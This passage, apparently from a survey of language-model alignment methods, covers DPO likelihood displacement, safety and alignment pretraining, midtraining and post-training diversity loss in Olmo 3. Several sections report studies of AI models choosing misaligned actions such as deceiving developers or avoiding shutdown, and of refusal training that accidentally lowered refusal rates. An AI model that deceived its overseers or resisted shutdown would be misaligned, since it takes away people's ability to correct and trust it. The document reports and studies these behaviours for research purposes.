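Rafailov and colleagues described each training step as raising the better answer and lowering the worse one. Those are indeed the two parts of the update, but both parts change the same weights. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out the combined effect. Let g⁺ be the gradient of the better answer's log-probability, a list of numbers showing how strongly each weight affects it, and g⁻ the same for the worse answer. After one small step,

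change in log p(y⁺) ≈ C ( |g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻ ),

change in log p(y⁻) ≈ C ( g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|² ),

where C is a positive number and the dot product g⁺·g⁻ is large when the same changes to the weights raise both answers. If |g⁺|² is 4, |g⁻|² is 9 and the dot product is 5, the better answer changes by −1 and the worse one by −4 (in units of C). Both fall, and the margin grows by 3.

Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. They often found that the worse answer had the larger gradient, which can make both answers less likely. When the better answer has the larger gradient, both can become more likely, which works against training meant to stop a model from giving unsafe answers.

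Shared wording makes the dot product larger. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two answers were "Positive." and "Negative.", the better answer became more likely. When both continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the better answer became less likely, and it fell further as the shared ending got longer. In their simplified model, the word that differs gains probability and the shared words after it lose probability. Training raises the probability of the shared words after the right label and lowers it after the wrong one, but each update affects both because the contexts are so similar. The decrease outweighs the increase because the model assigns the ending a lower probability after the wrong label, which makes the gradient there larger.

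### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so when both answers in a pair lose probability, others must gain it. The loss has no term for answers outside the training data, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) measured a shift of probability towards them.

In the Australian example, suppose the only training pair prefers C, "The capital is Canberra", to B, "Canberra". Training changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.89, 0.01 and 0.10. At β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.57, because C is now ten times as likely as B. But both correct answers have become less likely, and the probability of the wrong answer, "Sydney", has risen to 89 percent.

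Several groups had noticed that the probabilities of preferred answers fall before *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of the causes and consequences. The paper named the effect likelihood displacement. The displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

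Their simplest experiment used statements that a model accepts or rejects with one token. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then trained each with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference trained | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained most include |
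|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings of it |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah" |

Razin and colleagues explain this geometrically. A language model turns the text so far into a hidden vector, and every token in the vocabulary also has a vector. The more closely a token's vector aligns with the hidden vector, the more likely the token is. DPO pushes the hidden vector along the difference between the vectors of the preferred and the rejected token. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, presumably including their negative meaning. Subtracting one from the other cancels the common part, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

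Yuan and colleagues proved that preferred one-word answers do not become less likely, but their proof keeps the hidden vectors fixed and trains only the last layer. Razin and colleagues let the hidden vectors change too, as ordinary fine-tuning does, and found that preferred one-word answers can then become less likely.

Another mechanism is the squeezing effect, which *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes as every answer losing probability except the one the model is most confident in. In the Australian example, that answer is "Sydney". *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes squeezing from a pattern in which the preferred and rejected answers simply both become less likely, and from a third in which answers that were already unlikely lose a disproportionate amount of probability. Squeezing also makes a model's outputs less varied, which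 is discussed in the Olmo 3 case.

### Training on refusals that produced fewer refusals

For answers of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity from the same theory, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H⁺ is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over all positions of the better answer and H⁻ the sum for the worse one, then

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − |H⁺|².

This score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition for the better answer to become less likely, but it uses hidden vectors instead of gradients and takes one pass through the data, without any training. To test it, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in public preference datasets by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a model on each group. The better answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring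 group. The number of edits separating the two answers, which an earlier paper had given as the cause of the fall, did not predict it.

They then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more reliably. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model marked refusals as better, and a reward model broke ties. Both models already refused often, so more than 70 percent of the pairs were two refusals.

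DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training did not reward helpfulness, which is often why developers accept fewer refusals. It taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, but both refusals became less likely and the lost probability shifted to answers that complied.

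Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15 percent also worked, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to score low, while pairs with two answers of the same kind scored high. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant answers, lowered the refusal rate.

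BALIGN, from the previous section, also keeps 5 percent of the pairs, but it might keep different ones. Part of its risk score is low when the model gives both answers about the same probability, which is probably true of many pairs of similar refusals. A filter meant to prevent forgetting could therefore keep pairs that cause displacement.

Filtering also throws away most of the data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still treats displacement as a critical weakness of methods like DPO, and argues that ambiguous pairs may contain useful information even when a margin-based loss can't use them safely.

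### Adding a next-token term for the better answer

A more direct repair puts the better answer's own probability into the loss. DPO-Positive, as Yuan and colleagues present it, adds a penalty inside the exponential whenever the better answer falls below its starting probability, which raises the loss:

loss = log( 1 + exp( −β [ Δ(y⁺) − Δ(y⁻) ] + λ max(0, −Δ(y⁺)) ) ).

If the better answer has gained probability, the penalty is zero and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, instead added plain next-token training on the better answer, averaged over its n tokens:

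loss = DPO loss − α log p(y⁺) / n.

The next-token training here uses the preferred answer instead of the pretraining text used in PPO-ptx. The table shows the three losses for the earlier example, with β = 0.1, λ = 0.5, α = 1 and a preferred answer of 50 tokens.

| Log-probability of better and worse answer | DPO | DPO-Positive | DPO with next-token term |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 and −20 (start) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.09 |
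| −25 and −45 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| −15 and −35 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

With these settings, DPO-Positive gives the displaced outcome a higher loss than the starting model. With the term from Pang and colleagues, the displaced outcome still has a lower loss than the starting model, but if two models have the same margin, the one that makes the preferred answer more likely now has the lower loss.

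Pang and colleagues tested their loss on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each training problem, then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. Before this training, the model solved 55.6 percent of the test problems. One round of DPO raised this to 61.8 percent, and one round with the added term raised it to 73.1 percent. After four rounds with the added term, each using new solutions from the latest model, accuracy reached 81.6 percent. The log-probability of the correct solutions fell under plain DPO and rose with the added term.

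Next-token training alone was not enough. Fine-tuning only on the correct solutions gave 65.2 percent and made the incorrect solutions more likely too. Running DPO after that fine-tuning gave 60.3 percent, so the next-token term has to be active during preference training.

Yuan and colleagues compared several losses on a summarisation dataset. Plain DPO made both the better and the worse answer less likely, while DPO-Positive and three other losses that directly reward the better answer's probability made that answer more likely. Their formulas also predict that a larger weight on the better answer makes it easier to raise that answer's probability but harder to lower the worse one's, because the two probabilities remain coupled. In the refusal experiment, a next-token term prevented the drop in refusals but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

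*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the derivation of DPO to address this problem, replacing the KL divergence with other measures of distance from the reference model.

### Weighting and masking tokens

Adding a next-token term does not change the penalty on the worse answer, including its good parts. An incorrect solution may contain nine correct steps and one wrong number, and DPO penalises the whole solution. By the chain rule, Δ(y) is a sum with one term per token, and DPO gives every term the same weight. Several methods published in 2026 change this penalty.

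*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets the weight of very common tokens to zero. In HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, 69 kinds of token account for 55 percent of the text in the answers and 86 percent of what the two answers in a pair have in common. They are mostly words such as "the" and "is", punctuation and formatting. The method counts the tokens in the first 4,000 training pairs and gives zero weight to every kind that makes up more than 0.2 percent of the total. The model still reads these tokens as context, but they no longer count towards the margin.

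Saini and colleagues tested how much preference information the common tokens hold by scoring edited answers with an existing reward model. With the complete answers, the model's scores agreed with the human annotators' preferences 67.8 percent of the time. Agreement fell to 51.7 percent with only the common tokens, which is close to chance, and to 61.4 percent with the common tokens removed. Removing the same number of random tokens instead gave 56.7 percent.

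Masking raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate from 49.7 to 52.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo judges the answers, and from 52.1 to 53.4 percent on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts. The Arena-Hard figures each have an uncertainty of about 0.6 points. Masking also made the gradients of the better and worse answers less alike at every checkpoint tested. Saini and colleagues don't claim that masking eliminates entanglement, since common tokens still change indirectly through the shared weights.

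A fixed list of words takes no account of context. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate weight for each token of the worse answer. It compares the token's gradient with the gradient of the better answer in the same pair and with the average gradient of all better answers in the dataset. If the token's gradient points the same way as either, making the token less likely would also make good answers less likely, so the token gets a smaller weight. Separate gradients over all of a model's parameters would take too much computation, so the method calculates them once, before training, over a small set of added parameters.

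They trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs. Averaged over 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering, GAW-PO scored 0.97 points higher than DPO and 0.65 points higher than the best rival method. The gap between GAW-PO and DPO widened when they reduced β. DPO got sharply worse while GAW-PO kept improving, as one would expect if much of the damage from strong preference pressure comes from penalising useful tokens. However, GAW-PO's formula keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so even the most harmful token receives a smaller penalty than under DPO. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of distributing the penalty better from the effect of weakening it overall.

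*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the derivation at the level of tokens. Its method, TBPO, applies the Bradley–Terry model at each position, comparing the next token of the better answer with the next token of the worse one. Z cancels in DPO because both answers follow the same prompt, but in TBPO the two tokens follow different beginnings once the answers diverge, so a correction remains. One version of TBPO trains a small extra network to estimate it. If the better answer is already clearly ahead, the correction reduces the credit given to its next token.

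Nguyen and colleagues report that TBPO gives better answers, more stable training and more varied outputs than DPO and earlier token-level methods. But it assumes that the preference for a whole answer holds at every position, even where the worse answer contains a good step. It is also aimed less directly at protecting shared content than the other two methods.

### When a fall in likelihood is harmless

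Some fall in the likelihood of preferred answers may be a normal part of DPO. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, a later paper by some of DPO's inventors, give a short proof. For answers sampled from the reference model,

average of Δ(y) = − KL divergence of the reference from the trained model.

A divergence is never negative, so the average log-probability of the reference model's answers can only go down. This is because the logarithmic rule is strictly proper, meaning that no other model predicts those answers as well as the reference model. Developers often fine-tune on the preferred answers before starting DPO. If the reference model has learned the distribution of the preferred answers, any later change to its distribution makes them less likely on average.

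Such a fall can accompany an improvement. Suppose a fine-tuned model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.6, "The capital is Canberra" with probability 0.4 and "Sydney" with probability 0, and annotators give the full sentence a reward of 1 and the single word 0. At β = 0.5, the optimal probabilities for the two correct answers are about 0.17 and 0.83. The average log-probability of the fine-tuning answers falls from −0.67 to −1.14, yet every answer is still correct and more of them have the form annotators prefer.

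The experiments in *From r to Q* agree with the proof. DPO made preferred summaries less likely when a 2.8-billion-parameter model had been fine-tuned first. Without that fine-tuning, they stayed more likely on average than at the start. But the proof concerns an average and doesn't show which answers become more likely. The paper warns that DPO shifts probability from all the training data to extrapolated answers, which could lead to overfitting.

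The size of the drop in a preferred answer's probability doesn't show whether the drop is harmful. In the one-token experiments, "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 on Llama-3-8B without harm, because other spellings of "yes" replaced it. "No" fell only from 0.65 to 0.44 on Gemma-2B, but some of that probability went to the opposite answer. Developers therefore have to sample from the trained model and check what it writes. This is easy for refusals and for mathematics, where a program can sort the answers. For open-ended chat, Razin and colleagues take DPO's good results on general benchmarks as a sign that displacement is often benign, though they could not characterise in general which answers become more likely.

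GSM8K falls between these cases. Plain DPO made the correct solutions in its training pairs less likely but still raised test accuracy by 6 points. Much of the lost probability must therefore have gone to other correct solutions, or at least not to wrong ones. Adding the next-token term raised accuracy by another 11 points. Displacement may explain part of that difference, but the term also further trains the model on correct solutions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

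## Human preferences applied during pretraining

InstructGPT and DPO both start from a model that has learned to imitate its training text, and the alignment tax arises when preference training changes that model. Developers could instead apply preferences while the model is still learning to predict text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tests whether this reduces the tax. It compares small models pretrained with plain next-token prediction to small models pretrained with one of five objectives that also use a preference score.

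### Five objectives that use a score

A program first splits every document into segments (sentences of prose or lines of code) and gives each segment s a score R(s). The last column of the table shows each objective's optimum in the Australian example. In that example, each answer is treated as a separate document, the correct answers score 1, "Sydney" scores 0, and β is 0.5.

| Objective | What training maximises | Optimal probabilities of A, B and C |
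|---|---|---|
| Plain next-token prediction | log p(s) | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| Filtering | log p(s), after dropping documents with a low average score | 0, 0.60, 0.40 |
| Conditional training | log p(label, s), where the label is "good" or "bad" | 0, 0.60, 0.40 after "good" |
| Unlikelihood | log p(s) if R(s) is above a threshold, otherwise α Σ log(1 − p(token)) | 0, 0.60, 0.40 |
| Reward-weighted regression (RWR) | exp(R(s)/β) log p(s) | 0.12, 0.53, 0.35 |
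| Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) | the same, with weight exp((R(s) − V)/β) | 0.12, 0.53, 0.35 |

In AWR, V is the model's prediction of the score, which it learns alongside the text. V is the same for all three answers here, so it cancels. RWR multiplies each answer's share of the text by exp(R/β), so its optimum is the KL-penalised optimum of RLHF, with the training text as the reference distribution. Filtering, conditional training and unlikelihood all lead to Dymetman's filtered model, which gives only correct answers, in their original ratio.

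Conditional training changes the data but keeps the ordinary cross-entropy loss. A program scores each segment and puts a special "good" token before those that score above a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. The model then learns to predict the marked text. To generate text, developers start each output with the "good" token, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed it in training.

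Labelling the training text "good" or "bad" avoids the conflict between prediction and preference in the Australian example. A perfect predictor of the labelled text writes "bad" and then "Sydney" half the time, and "good" and then one of the Canberra answers the other half. The overall shares are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the cross-entropy is still 1.03 nats (0.69 for the label and 0.34 for the answer), but every answer after "good" is correct. RLHF had to give up predictive accuracy to achieve this because it used one distribution for both prediction and preference, whereas the label lets the model keep two.

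### Results on small models

All the models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The three tasks were to avoid toxic text, to avoid personal information such as email addresses, and to write Python code that follows PEP8, the language's style guide. An automatic toxicity classifier, personal information detector and style checker were used in place of human judges.

Korbak and colleagues compared the models on two measures. The first was a misalignment score, which averages the scores of 4,096 texts written by the model and reverses the sign so that lower is better. The second was the KL divergence from GPT-3 (or, for Python, from a 12-billion-parameter code model), a rough measure of general ability. This second measure gives better results to models trained the way GPT-3 was, so it can exaggerate how much general ability is lost with the other objectives.

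Conditional training was the only method on the best trade-off curve in all three tasks, meaning that no other preference objective beat it on preference satisfaction or ability without doing worse on the other. It lowered the toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering was best or second best at satisfying the preferences, but it lost the most ability on the personal information and Python tasks. The two methods have the same ideal output, so conditional training probably keeps more ability because the model also learns from the text that filtering discards. Unlikelihood worked well only against toxicity. RWR and AWR improved the scores slightly but lost considerable ability.

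On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, conditional training was slightly more accurate than plain pretraining. It did worse on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where only filtering matched plain pretraining, and only on pass@100. Its outputs were also slightly less varied. When another model searched for prompts that provoke bad text, every objective's score kept worsening over ten rounds, but conditional training still scored up to ten times better than plain pretraining on toxicity and personal information.

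Korbak and colleagues then compared applying preferences throughout pretraining with applying them only late. For the late runs, they took models trained only on next-token prediction for 50 or 90 percent of pretraining and applied the preference objectives for the remaining tokens. For personal information, the misalignment score was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 with preferences only in the last half and 0.0023 with preferences only in the last tenth. They concluded that learning undesirable behaviour and then unlearning it works worse than avoiding it from the start.

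But the model trained with preferences throughout also had labels on two or ten times as much text, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of applying preferences earlier from the effect of labeling more text. The comparison also leaves out RLHF, which performed poorly in early trials.

### Rewriting and tagging web text

Filtering is the most familiar of these methods outside research labs. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 papers on language models and their data and identified eight strategies for removing harmful text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining filtering with safety training. The developers filtered sexual content and personal data from the pretraining text, then trained a separate safety model and merged its behaviour into the final model.

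Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to keep the information in harmful text while changing its presentation. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Classifiers scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote pages scored 1 to 3 to explain the risks. Pages scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then short lessons about why the request is wrong.

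All the models then received the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals. After this, they rarely complied with harmful requests. Differences appeared when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, the harmless school mathematics problems from the previous section. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after this fine-tuning, and the average score on nine general benchmarks.

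| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) | General benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8 | 42.8 |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6 | 43.5 |
| With refusals also added | 25.1 | not given |
| With moral lessons also added | 20.0 | 42.9 |

A final measure cut the rate to about 8 percent. It resembles conditional training, but the program scatters a warning token through harmful passages instead of labelling every segment. During generation, a search procedure called SafeBeam drops the half of candidate continuations most likely to lead to the warning token. When the team introduced the token only during instruction tuning, the rate after mathematics tuning was about 30 percent.

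The average benchmark score hardly changed, but these small models had little room to score lower. They scored about 27 percent on MMLU, a four-choice test where guessing gives 25 percent. On GSM8K, the score fell from 7.0 percent with unfiltered text to 4.7 percent with all the added data.

### Documents about well-behaved AI systems

A second line of work adds text about how AI systems should behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that stories and articles about dangerous AI teach models to predict that an AI assistant will behave dangerously. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They added synthetic documents to the training data for two of these models, making up about 1 percent of the total. In these documents, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either badly or well.

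The test asked the model, as an AI assistant, to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The team had written the documents to match one set of questions, so a second set without matching documents is the fairer test.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, matching questions (%) | Misaligned choices, other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
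| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The effect survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on well-behaved examples chose the misaligned action on 9 percent of the matching questions, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. But the post-training data mostly concerned toxic content and misuse, so the comparison doesn't show what post-training aimed at the same risks could have achieved.

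The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49 to 45 percent when the added documents were included throughout pretraining. Much of the drop came from two tests, elementary science questions (85 to 74) and physical common sense (66 to 55). Each pretraining run was too expensive to repeat, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

### Starting early or late

Newer experiments give little support to the idea that applying preferences earlier is always better. Tice and colleagues also added the documents only in the last 1 percent of training, using about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model that had the documents throughout. It averaged 47 percent on tests of ability, 2 points higher than the other model.

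*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the data from *Safety Pretraining* and varied when the interventions began. Its 1.7-billion-parameter models were trained on 600 billion tokens, switching from only safe text to the mixture with rewritten pages and refusals after 0, 20 or 60 percent of the tokens. With ordinary sampling, the base models that switched at 20 or 60 percent were the safest, and after fine-tuning on mathematics, a switch at about 20 percent worked best. With SafeBeam, using the mixture from the start worked best, presumably because the model had more time to learn what the warning token means.

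General ability was slightly higher with an early start, at 37.2 percent for a start at 0 and 35.6 percent for a start at 60. Starting early also gave the model more safety data, the same confound as in the 2023 experiment. But safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety data, so timing appears to have some effect of its own.

### Do models need bad examples?

Training only on safe text made models less safe in both 1.7-billion-parameter studies. In the table above, harmful requests succeeded more often after this training. Of the four base models that Sam and colleagues compared, the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. Maini and colleagues think a model can't learn how to respond to harmful requests without any exposure to them.

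*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a related effect in versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. More toxic pretraining text made the base model more toxic, but it also gave toxicity a clearer direction in the model's internal representations. Methods that suppress toxicity by adjusting those representations then worked better and reduced general ability less. *Alignment Pretraining* hints at the same effect, since the model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up less misaligned after post-training than the one trained on unfiltered data.

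A developer can let a model read bad text without training it to write any. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) keeps risky tokens in the context but doesn't train the model to predict them. The model still has to predict the harmless words that follow, which requires understanding the risky ones. Models trained this way became better at recognising toxic text without producing more of it. Unlikelihood training, by contrast, lowers the probability of bad tokens.

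The case for removing data is stronger when the aim is to keep a model from having certain knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters pretraining data for this purpose, so that people who tamper with an openly released model can't easily restore the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless test case. Removing individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, and harmed other abilities less. With token filtering, their largest models needed 7,000 times as much computation to reach the same level of medical ability. They could still train these models to behave as intended when asked about medicine, so a model doesn't always need bad examples in its pretraining data.

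### Scoring a huge corpus

All these methods except adding new documents need a score or label for a huge amount of text. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), argues that running a reward model takes little computation compared with pretraining, and mentions later work that got good results on toxicity by labelling only a fraction of the text. How much computation scoring adds depends on the size of the scoring model relative to the model being trained. By a common rule of thumb, reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. One of the classifiers in *Safety Pretraining* had 7 billion parameters. If it read all 600 billion tokens, it used more computation than pretraining the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but the same scoring would add only about 2 percent to the computation needed to pretrain a 100-billion-parameter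 model on those tokens.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) proposes a more compute-intensive version, in which a post-trained model rewrites poor text and judges the new model's continuations for quality, safety and factuality.

Accurate harm labels are hard to get. Llama 3.1 8B gave an article about robotic sunglasses a harm score of 4 because of "potential radiation exposure", which is one reason Maini and colleagues chose other classifiers. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) trained a harm classifier that reached an F1 score of 85 percent, and most of its false positives were pages that report on harm, such as news. Filtering would delete those pages, while conditional training would still train the model on them, but with the wrong label. Rathi and Radford found that filtering can still work with noisy labels if pretraining is long enough.

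Toxicity and code style are also easier to detect than truth. To label "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as bad, the scorer needs information about which city is the capital.

### Does later training erase the gain?

The mathematics tuning in *Safety Pretraining* was unrelated to safety. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when later data contradict what a model learned earlier. Midtraining is further next-token training on selected documents, between the main pretraining and post-training. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about a fictional charter that tells dispatchers how to assign crews fairly to trading voyages. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest.

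When the charter's choice later differed from the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13 percent. The other examples were consistent with either rule, so only those 164 showed which one to follow. In conversation, the model's answers still supported the charter about as often as before.

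Midtraining also only partly helped with rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. Compliance with two such rules rose from 19 to 53 percent in this model, and from 26 to 37 percent in one with 27 billion parameters. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once. They also relied on public recipes, so companies may have better methods.

The companies' own results are mixed. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that documents about the principles for its model Claude, together with stories about admirable AIs, improved behaviour on tests quite unlike the training text. According to Baines and colleagues, the technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), shows that such effects can persist through reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that they tend to disappear during training on reasoning.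 In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about their intended values and then fine-tuned both identically, and the models generalised to different values. This is consistent with the charter experiment, where midtraining determined the outcome as long as the later examples were compatible with more than one motive.

The effect of midtraining also depends on the kind of training that follows. In a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, midtraining on the charter raised compliance by 34 points when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning, although the assignments were again consistent with both motives. With written reasoning, the model often worked through the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

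## Olmo 3: how post-training narrows a model's outputs

A model's answers to the same prompt can grow more alike even as they become more accurate and more popular with judges. Most tests don't detect this loss of output diversity because they evaluate one answer at a time. The loss matters to anyone who asks for ten story ideas, takes a vote among several solutions or wants more than one side of a disputed question. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss through Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released the training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after every stage of post-training.

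### Three lineages from one base model

The study covers 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters: the base model and 12 descendants in three lineages.

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning traces generated by other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO followed on about 200,000 pairs, and then RLVR without a KL penalty on about 105,000 prompts.

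The Instruct models answer directly. Their training started from the Think model as it was after SFT, and continued with SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, with the reasoning traces removed. DPO and the same kind of reinforcement learning followed.

The six RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. The rewards were for mathematics, code, instruction following or general tasks.

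### Four measures of diversity

For each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers and compared them in four ways, after removing any written reasoning.

| Measure | What it compares | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical (EAD) | Number of distinct words and phrases, adjusted for length | 0 to 1, higher for more varied wording |
| Semantic (SBERT) | Average distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each answer's meaning | 0 for the same meaning, near 1 for unrelated answers |
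| Logical (NLI) | A classifier's estimate of whether answers imply or contradict each other | 0 if they imply each other, above 1 if contradictions dominate |
| Vendi score | Effective number of distinct answers | 1 to 16 |

The Vendi score is the exponential of an entropy, much like perplexity. It uses the same embeddings as the semantic measure, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

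The 15 tasks range from school mathematics and code to summaries, stories and conversations about contested topics. All models used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely, and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens. The base model's average semantic diversity was 0.32 at these settings and 0.37 at its recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1, so the losses below are measured from a slightly lowered baseline.

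### Where the diversity disappears

The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Almost all of the Think models' loss of diversity happened during SFT. The Instruct models had already been through the Think lineage's SFT, which left diversity at 38 percent of the base level. Further SFT on broader data raised it to 62 percent, with increases on 13 of the 15 tasks. The −38 in the table for Instruct SFT therefore combines a steep loss with a partial recovery.

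Averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the Instruct lineage, reinforcement learning reduced diversity by 37 percent of the base level on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where a single solution method tends to dominate. In the Think lineage, the same stage slightly increased diversity on most tasks.

Post-training narrowed the meaning of outputs far more than their wording. In the Think models' stories, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so judging variety by vocabulary alone would suggest that post-training had increased it.

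### Better stories that resemble each other

The conflict between quality and diversity is clearest in story writing. By the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct outputs, the base model's 16 stories for a prompt were equivalent to 6.9 distinct stories, while the final Think and Instruct models' stories were equivalent to only 2.6. But GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, preferred a story from either of these final models to one from the base model 97 percent of the time. The RL-Zero models kept all of the base model's variety and won about half of their comparisons with it.

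The judge compared two stories at a time, so its choice could not reflect the winner's similarity to 15 others. Preference training has the same limitation when annotators compare pairs of answers, because a pair doesn't show how often the model repeats itself. The 97 percent figure may also be partly due to a weak opponent, since a base model often doesn't treat a writing prompt as a request. The narrowing looks milder on the logical measure, which stayed above 1 for every model, so the stories still made incompatible claims about what happened.

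### Suppressing the written reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues found that stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answered did not recover diversity on any task. They inserted an empty reasoning section, which made the models answer at once. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 32 on geometry problems, but diversity on mathematics, code and open conversation stayed about the same or fell. They conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's weights.

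Their own measurements contradict the second claim for summaries. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, the intervention doubled semantic diversity from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, diversity rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 for the base model. But quality fell. The judge preferred 13 percent of the TL;DR summaries to a reference summary, down from 38 percent, and 50 percent of the news summaries, down from 98 percent. Bad summaries can differ in many ways, so much of the recovered variety may be useless. The intervention also puts the models in a situation that did not occur in their training.

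### Removed errors and real narrowing

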